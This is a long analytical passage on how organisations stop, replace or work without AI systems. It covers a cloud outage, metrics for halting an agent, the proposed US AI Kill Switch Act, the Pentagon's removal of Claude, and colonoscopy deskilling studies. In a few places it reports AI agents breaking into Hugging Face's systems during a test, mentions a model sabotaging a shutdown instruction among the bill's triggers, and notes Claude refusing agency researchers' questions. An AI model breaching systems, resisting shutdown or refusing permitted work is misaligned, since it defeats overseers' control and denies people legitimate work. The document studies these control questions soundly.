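Microsoft 365, which many organisations use for email, meetings and documents, failed around the world on 12 and 13 November 2026. The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage* (2026) reported that a configuration update had apparently overloaded some servers, and that when Microsoft tried a fix, servers that had recovered became unresponsive again as traffic returned to them. Tilo (2026) reported in *Months-old bug behind global Microsoft 365 outage, executive says* that the underlying fault was a bug several months old. Neither AI nor a cyberattack was responsible. As at Knight, an old fault had gone unnoticed and an early repair failed.

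*The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, says that the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend even after Microsoft's began to recover. The council checked its services and brought them back one at a time, and all were running by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. Microsoft said its outage lasted about 24 hours, so the checks and staged return kept Hamilton's services closed for considerably longer than the fault itself. Residents could still pay bills at the council's counter, which made it easier to wait.

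According to the article, a supplier can report that its service is working, but only the customer can establish which of its own transactions went through. In its hypothetical example of an agent, a hospital purchasing system orders medical supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. A staff member phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. The agent's last saved record still shows the order as unconfirmed, so the agent may order everything again when the connection returns.

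A standard precaution is to give each order a unique number so that the supplier's system can detect and ignore repeats. This fails if the supplier deletes the numbers too soon or the agent creates a new one when it retries. Eurasia Review also warns that the agent, the control that overrides it and the backup system may all depend on the same login service. If that service goes down, the firm loses its backup as well as its means of stopping the agent.

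### Measuring a stop

Halt time covers only the first part of this work. Three further measures cover the rest:

- **Share of actions stopped** is C ÷ (C + D), where C is the number of pending actions that the firm cancels after the order to stop and D is the number that take effect anyway.
- **Time to reconcile records** runs from the halt until the firm knows the true status of every action in the affected period.
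- **Cost of unwinding** is what the firm spends or loses in reversing unwanted actions, plus its losses on any it cannot reverse.

Suppose the car-parts wholesaler also has an agent that orders stock, and one morning it starts ordering ten times too much. By ten o'clock 500 bad orders have gone through and another 380 are waiting for suppliers to accept them. A manager gives the instruction to stop, and the agent sends 20 more orders before it halts two minutes later. The wholesaler cancels 300 of the 400 orders that were pending or new, so the share of actions stopped is 75%.

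Staff now have to check all 900 orders with the suppliers. At ten minutes each, this takes 150 hours, or a little over four days for five people working seven hours a day. They find 600 unwanted deliveries worth €300 each on average. If suppliers take them all back for a 15% fee, and transport costs €15 per order, the returns cost €36,000 plus the staff's time. A report that gave only the two-minute halt time would leave out this work and expense.

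Counting actions can mislead when they differ greatly in size. A firm that cancels 99 payments of €100 and misses one of €1 million has stopped 99% of its payments but less than 1% of the money, so it should report both figures. The cost of unwinding decisions the system has already made is also separate from reversion cost, which comes from making later decisions without the system. A firm that stops a faulty system for good may have to pay both.

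Few firms seem to have tested whether they can stop an agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a July 2026 Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security software, so it has an interest in a high figure, and some of these firms may have an untested switch that works.

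Tests carry some risk too. Knight ran a disaster recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and the following Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to produce automated quotes. The mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. A useful drill would therefore include the restart and a check that the system is using live data again before it acts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

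Knight owned and used the software it had to stop. The developer of a hosted AI model can stop it for everyone, while a customer can only stop using it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, deals with shutdowns by developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

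The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI developers to be technically able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to act after certain incidents, including a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government could not shut a model down directly and that the developer would carry out the order. A developer that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

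Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors would have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety. Even if it passes, the bill might not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it excludes events during structured testing.

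A customer would get little warning of a shutdown. The developer would have to notify users as far as practicable after receiving the order, but the bill sets no notice period, and a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. If a model did serious damage at a chemical plant, the bank might lose the same model that day, even if its lending decisions had been good.

Critics object that a forced halt could do serious harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that it could disrupt firms' work overnight, and cause economic damage if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who sees some value in a kill switch, expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Both men work for security vendors, but their concern is reasonable, because a halt would affect all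 of one developer's customers at once while competitors using another developer's model carried on.

The bill's drafters anticipated some of this. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, along with milder measures such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities. Another listed measure is moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If the backup is another AI model, this is only substitution. Returning to an earlier version might fail for the same reason Knight's rollback did, since that version could share the fault that led to the order.

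The objection is also incomplete, because firms can lose a model without any such law, through an outage or a supplier's decision to withdraw it. Blocking the bill would remove one cause of disruption but leave firms just as dependent on the model. That dependence would also give Homeland Security more reason to leave a problem alone. Like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, it would have less reason to step in as the cost of doing so rose, and that cost would include the losses of every firm that could not operate without the model.

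## An ordered removal: the Pentagon and Claude

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a developer to shut its model down. In 2026 the Department of Defense took a narrower step under powers it already had, ordering its staff and contractors to stop using Claude. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, Claude's developer, and announced a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Soon afterwards Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The government had taken similar action against foreign companies such as Huawei, but reportedly never against an American one, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

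The two sides had disagreed about terms of use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing rules prohibited the uses Anthropic was concerned about.

The military mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and point out patterns, a source told CBS News. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said Claude was closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent and had no connection to weapon commands. Claude advised the people who made the decisions, but Park's point about advisory software still applies, because advice can settle a decision when people have little time to look for alternatives. Mark Montgomery,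 a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was using AI to help process roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still involved.

### From the order to the exit

Sources date the formal designation to three different days, probably because it took three steps. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic's later court petition dates the written notice to 4 March, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March, according to Fortune (2026).

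The next day Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, in a memo that CBS News obtained. Only Davies could grant exemptions. To get one, a unit had to show that the work was critical to its mission and that it had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. The applications would be a valuable record of dependence, since each would name a job that a unit believed it could not do by hand or with another model.

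The removal started slowly. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use for operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By late August Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, claimed that more than 90% of the company's software was gone and that the rest would follow by the end of September (the Russian article *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена*, 2026). On 10 September he told reporters that "about 90%" had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply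 Chain Risk*).

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's determination | 3 March | 4 |
| Memo to commanders | 6 March | 7 |
| Report that over 90% was gone | 26 August | 180 |
| End of the memo's 180 days | 2 September | 187 |
| Michael's figure of about 90% | 10 September | 195 |
| Planned completion | 30 September | 215 |

If the last system moved on 30 September, the exit took about seven months and missed the memo's deadline by four weeks.

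The Pentagon kept Claude running on purpose, so the 215 days are not a halt time. Hegseth had said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services, much like the transition period that DORA requires in banks' contracts. In March, Reuters reported in an article carried by Military Times that the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran.

Michael's percentages do not quite give a reversion time either, even leaving aside what replaced Claude, because they measure how much the department had removed, not how well the work was going without it. An analyst whose new tool missed half of what Claude had found would still count as moved.

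### Conflicting accounts of the last 10%

Michael's figure did not rise between late August and 10 September, but he may have been counting different things. The August figure referred to Anthropic's software in all the department's systems, while *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) gave the September figure as a share of the classified AI workload. Both figures are also hard to interpret because neither has a stated unit. If the department had moved 180 of 200 systems but left the busiest until last, it could truthfully claim 90% while most of the work still ran on Claude.

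The accounts conflict most over Maven, Palantir's software platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven or Palantir work had moved "months ago", but sources reportedly told the BBC in late September that Claude was still in Maven. Michael's statement was on the record, which normally gives it more weight than a second-hand account of what sources said, but it is not conclusive because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in reporting a quick exit.

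Both accounts could be accurate. Palantir might have moved Maven's main functions to another model in the spring and kept Claude for a few minor ones, or users might have switched models while Claude stayed installed. An inventory of the dates when each part of Maven last called Claude would show which of these happened.

The October statement is also in some doubt. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that the Pentagon was not using it for war activities, supply-chain activities or "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposted parts of the interview. His answer is narrower than saying that all use has stopped. One possible exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The Russian article said that the National Security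 Agency, part of the Defense Department, had used Mythos for cyber operations despite the dispute. In May Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

### The right to order the removal

The designation was in court for almost the whole period. Hegseth had made it under two procurement laws, and Anthropic sued over both on 9 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law as a violation of the company's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority held that under this second law a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought both laws required such intent.

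Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation. The court's majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, although the law firm notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems. A customer that objects to limits like those Park describes, and cannot negotiate different ones, must either accept them or stop using the vendor's model.

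Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. A win for Anthropic would presumably let contractors use Claude on defence work again, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

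### Certification and rebuilt workflows

Swapping the models was quicker than getting a replacement approved. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But in early March the Pentagon had no other company's model on its classified systems, and any replacement first had to pass security reviews. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

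The department says it finished the whole removal in less time than Saunders's lower figure. Officials may have shortened the reviews, since Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked, or Saunders may have overestimated how long the reviews would take.

Recertification is mainly needed when a unit replaces one tool with another. The Pentagon's computers already had spreadsheet software, so a unit that went back to analysts and spreadsheets would have needed little or no new approval, but it would have needed enough analysts to do the work.

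Staff and contractors also had to rebuild the tools they had made around Claude. Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department had created agents to search vast amounts of data and expected to lose them in the move.

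Copying a prompt to a new model is rarely enough, because two models can respond differently to the same words. If an analyst has refined a prompt until Claude reliably lists every ship in a day's reports, a new model given that prompt might still leave out ships that a report identifies only by hull number. Someone has to run old reports through both models, compare the lists and adjust the prompt, then repeat the process for every other prompt the unit uses.

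Users also have to learn the new model's faults. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, expected slightly more of it just after the switch. People who had learned where Claude went wrong would keep checking for those errors while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users would be the most exposed, since they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

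### Waiting for a settlement

Part of the seven months was deliberate delay. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the six months ran out. Contractors and officials were also debating whether to move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way they could quickly reverse.

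People who delay like this may be making a sensible financial choice rather than being lazy or disloyal. Suppose a unit can move its workflows steadily over six months for $1 million, or wait four months and then rush the job for $1.5 million. If a settlement comes during the wait, the unit pays nothing. If the probability of a settlement is p, waiting costs (1 − p) × $1.5 million on average, which is less than $1 million whenever p is above one third. A manager who put the chance at 40% would expect to pay $900,000 by waiting, $100,000 less than by moving steadily.

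But other managers can make the same calculation. If most of them wait, the security reviewers receive six months' worth of applications in the last two months, and the rushed move costs more than planned. If no settlement comes, as happened here, the organisation has also lost four months it could have used to find out which systems were hardest to move.

Hegseth had the formal authority to order the removal, but he depended on people who knew where Claude was used and what relied on it. That knowledge gave them real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, over the pace of the removal. Many of them did not want Claude removed. One contractor said career IT staff hated the decision because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. The department also ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic, which suggests it did not already know the full extent of it.

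Fear of punishment discouraged staff from delaying. One official, who thought the change wasteful, said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Mixed signals from senior officials probably weakened that effect. As late as 3 September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

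A firm could easily face the same problem. If a new chief executive orders the pricing system removed, the pricing analysts may remember that the last two chief executives each stayed for 18 months, and decide to wait. Setting a separate deadline for each system, rather than one for all of them, would expose the delay earlier. Access that expires on a fixed date unless a named manager renews it would do the same, much like the expiring credentials that Sherlock recommends for agents.

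Delay also makes it harder to use the case to measure how long removal takes. The seven months included both necessary work and waiting, and the public timeline does not separate them. A department whose staff all wanted Claude gone might have finished much sooner.

### Back to Excel, or on to another model

Some work did go back to people. An official told Reuters in March that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, which Claude had done before. This is the clearest example of reversion in the case, but the evidence is one unnamed official's account, with no figures for how many tasks went back, how much longer they took or how many errors people made.

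Most of the work went to other AI models instead. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the Pentagon later reached agreements with Google, SpaceX, Nvidia and others. By September, Vincent reported, the department was moving to models from several suppliers. The case is therefore good evidence that a very large organisation can change its main AI supplier in roughly seven months, but weak evidence about whether it could manage without AI.

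Montgomery's account suggests that reverting to manual analysis might have been much harder than switching models. He said AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If one target took one analyst two days by hand, a thousand targets a day would keep 2,000 analysts fully occupied. Because another model took over, the military did not have to find more analysts, examine fewer targets or examine each one less carefully.

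Michael told reporters that users were happier with the replacements. He said people on Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, by contrast, one IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Michael was defending his department's decision, while the contractor and his colleagues disliked the change. The two statements were also made six months apart, and the models had changed in that time.

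Another official told Vincent that he could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. He blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where he could not build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. Those limits would have remained if Claude had been on the platform, so the gap reflects the different ways he could work on the two systems more than the switch between models.

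The Pentagon benefited from the passage of time in a way that a firm going back to human workers would not. A department that gave up Claude in March and had a newer rival model by September may have ended up with a better tool than it started with. People do not improve that quickly, and they may well get worse at a task they have stopped doing.

Michael said that relying on only one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the department's first priority was to have several. Having several models protects against a supplier that leaves, falls behind or insists on unacceptable terms. But it also makes AI more dependable, which may give managers less reason to keep people in practice.

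### Palantir and other contractors

Unlike the Pentagon, its contractors have market share to lose. Hegseth's first announcement barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Davies's narrower memo gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work, but left them free to use Claude for other customers.

Many contractors acted before the memo. In the week after Hegseth's announcement, Capital Brief quoted an investor, Harstrick, who said that most of his companies had large defence contracts and were interpreting the requirements very strictly. Some were already replacing Claude with another service. Reuters reported the same week that contractors including Lockheed Martin would probably remove it too. A small firm that depends on one large customer cannot risk testing the exact limits of that customer's order.

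Palantir was especially exposed because its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion. It had no say in the dispute, but it had to rebuild part of its product to keep the customer. Software companies that relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor were in a similar position, though the pressure on Palantir came from the buyer.

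Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how far the duty went. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advised contractors that they had no duty to remove Anthropic's products, or to certify that they had done so, unless a contracting officer directed it in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* more cautiously told defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses, which could be hard to find. A shipbuilder that had never bought Claude might still use a scheduling program whose vendor sends every request to Claude, so it could not safely certify anything until it had asked all its software vendors.

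For defence work, the order came close to making all contractors stop using Claude at once, so Lockheed Martin would not be at a disadvantage to a rival that had to give up the same model. But a company that sold planning software to both the army and hospitals, and removed Claude from everything to be safe, would compete for hospital contracts against firms that had kept it. Even then, it could use another company's AI, so any lost sales would reflect the difference between two models rather than the effect of giving up AI while competitors keep it.

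Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That loss does not measure what the removal cost its customers. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models substantial but gave no figure.

### How far the case applies to firms

Even as a measure of how long substitution takes, seven months is a poor estimate for an ordinary business. Classified networks and security reviews made the Pentagon slower than most firms would be. The car-parts wholesaler would need only its own managers' approval for a new pricing system.

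In other respects the Pentagon's position was easier than an ordinary firm's would be. Several of the largest AI companies wanted its business, and one had a deal ready within hours. A medium-sized insurer that lost its model could not expect that, particularly if the vendor's other customers were all looking for replacements too. The Pentagon could also keep the old model running while it installed new ones, whereas a firm whose supplier had become insolvent might have to manage without either. And the Pentagon would not lose customers to a competitor if its analysts worked more slowly for a few months, as a firm might.

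The Pentagon also had not depended on Claude for long. According to Anthropic's petition, the department began using it in March 2025, less than a year before the order. Staff who went back to Excel in March 2026 had probably used it for the same searches about a year earlier, and many of the people who had taught them were probably still there.

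## Retained skill: colonoscopy with the AI turned off

Press reports about Pentagon staff who went back to Excel do not show how well they did the work. Few employers could put a figure on this, because they never regularly measured the work before AI arrived. Colonoscopy is an exception. A specialist doctor, the endoscopist, guides a camera through the patient's large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

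The car-parts wholesaler has no equivalent, because nobody can say afterwards what the right price for a brake disc was. A bank may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake.

In colonoscopy, the AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so this is assistance rather than full delegation. Staff who hand over a whole task get much less practice than these doctors do and could lose more skill.

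### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

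| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval for the change of −10.5 to −1.6. It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

A retention ratio expresses this as a single number:

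retention ratio = unassisted performance now ÷ unassisted performance before adoption

The ratio here is 22.4 ÷ 28.4, or 0.79, so the endoscopists' unassisted detection rate was about four-fifths of its earlier level. The counts in the table give a rough 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.94.

The doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before they had any AI. After adoption, it was 25.3% with the AI and 22.4% without it. A hospital that compared only the two later rates would have concluded that the AI was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in the same way, if doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

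### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

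The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Such data would have helped to test the second possibility, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later unassisted patients were randomly assigned.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which alone should have raised the rate. But adjustment can only account for what the centres recorded, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

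The detection rate in examinations with AI is a further reason for caution. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the AI should have lifted the rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with AI was only 25.3%. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Switching the AI on and off at random shows what it adds at the time, but cannot separate these two explanations, because either one would lower the later rates both with and without AI.

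Chance may also have played a part. At the centre with the highest initial rate, the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at the centre with the lowest it barely changed. An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Without the centre that started highest, the overall rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the 95% interval for the change runs from about −9.5 to +0.6 percentage points, so it no longer excludes zero.

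Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. A year later Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classed the finding as a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it. Sánchez's description is more accurate, and three of the study's researchers have also called their work hypothesis-generating.

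### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They followed examinations from January 2021 to December 2023. To make the patients comparable, they used propensity score matching, which estimates from each patient's recorded characteristics how likely they were to be examined with AI, then pairs patients from different groups who had similar chances. Matching left 2,356 patients in each group.

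The researchers then kept a running tally of results, whose slope changes when a doctor's performance changes lastingly. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived sustained a higher rate than before in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Regression to the mean should have lowered the first group's rate, so its increase is somewhat more convincing.

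Matching makes the patients in the two kinds of room similar, but deskilling is a change over time. Three years of practice may have improved the doctors enough to hide some loss of skill from using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the findings but noted that the study covered a single centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team.

Henry and East raised a different problem in a February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors in the Japanese study had found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers without the AI, and Henry and East suggested that it might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's group answered the same month, in *Reply to Henry and East*, that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers found without AI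 and 16 with it. These cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors were unlikely to need AI to see them. The group thought unmeasured differences between patients were the more likely cause.

The letters do not settle whether the doctors lost skill, since distraction by the AI would affect examinations while it is on. But they show a weakness in the detection rate, which counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large, dangerous one. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. If these doctors lost skill, it may have been mostly skill at spotting minor growths.

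### Before, during and after AI in Norway

The Norwegian trial comes closest to a real switch-off. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more. This measure doesn't require laboratory confirmation, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

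| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.96 |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.14 |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. The ratio of 1.14 is misleading as evidence that the less experienced doctors learned from the AI and kept the benefit. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the better doctors counted for more. If each doctor counts equally, the average falls from 31.8% to 30.1%, a ratio of 0.95.

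A small study of Polish doctors gives some support to the more optimistic view. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unassisted examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With only three doctors in each group, the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training. The study also doesn't show that junior software developers learn as well when AI writes their code, because trainee doctors still do the examination themselves when AI draws a box around a polyp.

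### How the results could fit together

The results for experienced doctors in Poland and Norway are closer than the headlines suggest. The rough 95% interval for the Norwegian ratio, 0.84 to 1.10, overlaps the Polish interval of 0.66 to 0.94. Both studies are compatible with a true loss of about 10% in each country.

The real effects might also differ, and Pedersen and colleagues emphasise timing as a reason. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Earlier researchers had found that endoscopists' eyes move less across the screen when AI is on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box might keep waiting on a day when it is off, but lose the habit once it is gone for good. In that case 0.79 would be a reasonable estimate for the first day of an outage but too low for a permanent exit.

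If doctors mainly got worse at spotting adenomas under 5 mm, the Norwegian outcome measure would have missed the decline. Experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

This evidence does not rule out the simplest explanation, that the Polish patients changed rather than the doctors. Together, the studies give moderate grounds for worrying about lost skill, but they do not provide a figure that a firm could put in its exit plan.

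### The time needed to recover

None of these studies tracked how unassisted performance recovered after AI was permanently removed. The Polish comparison ended while the AI was still in use, and the Japanese centre kept AI in half its rooms. Pedersen and colleagues removed it, but they reported one average for the whole period afterwards, which could hide a short dip in performance.

For example, the experienced Norwegian doctors did about 174 examinations each after the AI was removed. Suppose one doctor's rate was normally 28%, fell to 22% for the first 20 examinations and then recovered completely. The average for the period would be 27.3%, almost the same as before. The dip would still matter to those 20 patients, and to a hospital deciding how many extra staff to have on hand in the first weeks.

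These studies therefore estimate how much skill people lost but not how long they need to regain it, and reversion time depends on both. A firm whose staff drop to 79% of their former performance needs some overtime if they recover in two weeks, but it may need to hire if recovery takes a year. To measure recovery time, researchers would have to record performance every week after the AI is withdrawn, starting on the first day.

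### Testing a firm's own staff

A firm can adapt this approach if it starts before it introduces the AI. Suppose an insurer plans to give its claims handlers a model that recommends whether to pay. It first has a panel of senior staff review a sample of past decisions, and the panel judges 80% of them correct. Once the model is in use, software hides its recommendation on a random 5% of new claims. The handlers decide these claims without the model, and the panel reviews the results without knowing which claims had AI help. If managers chose the unassisted claims, they would probably pick the easy ones.

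If handlers now get 70% of the unassisted claims right, the retention ratio is 70 ÷ 80, or about 0.88. But the claims may have become harder, just as the patients in Poland may have changed. The insurer can check this by giving the model to some randomly chosen teams a year later than others. If the waiting teams' accuracy has fallen from 80% to 76%, the fair comparison is 70 ÷ 76, or 0.92, so about a third of the apparent loss was not due to AI. A firm with only one team could instead set aside old cases with known answers and have staff decide a new batch of them each year.

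For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 72%, the insurer needs about 440 reviewed claims from before adoption and another 440 from afterwards. It needs that many for each experience level it wants to examine separately. At the 5% rate, a firm with 10,000 claims a year could collect 500 unassisted ones, enough for one overall result but not for a separate result on new recruits.

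Separate results are still useful when the sample is large enough, because an average can hide opposite trends. A firm should also calculate the ratio for each person before averaging, to avoid the problem with the less experienced Norwegians. People who joined after the AI was introduced have no earlier score, so the firm has to compare them with earlier recruits' scores after the same time in the job.

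Staff can have a good ratio and still work below an acceptable standard. According to Orzeszko and colleagues, guidelines recommend a detection rate of at least 25%. The Polish average fell from above that level to below it, whereas a group that fell from 40% to 32% would have a similar ratio and still meet the guideline. A firm therefore needs its own minimum standard and should record how many staff meet it without AI.

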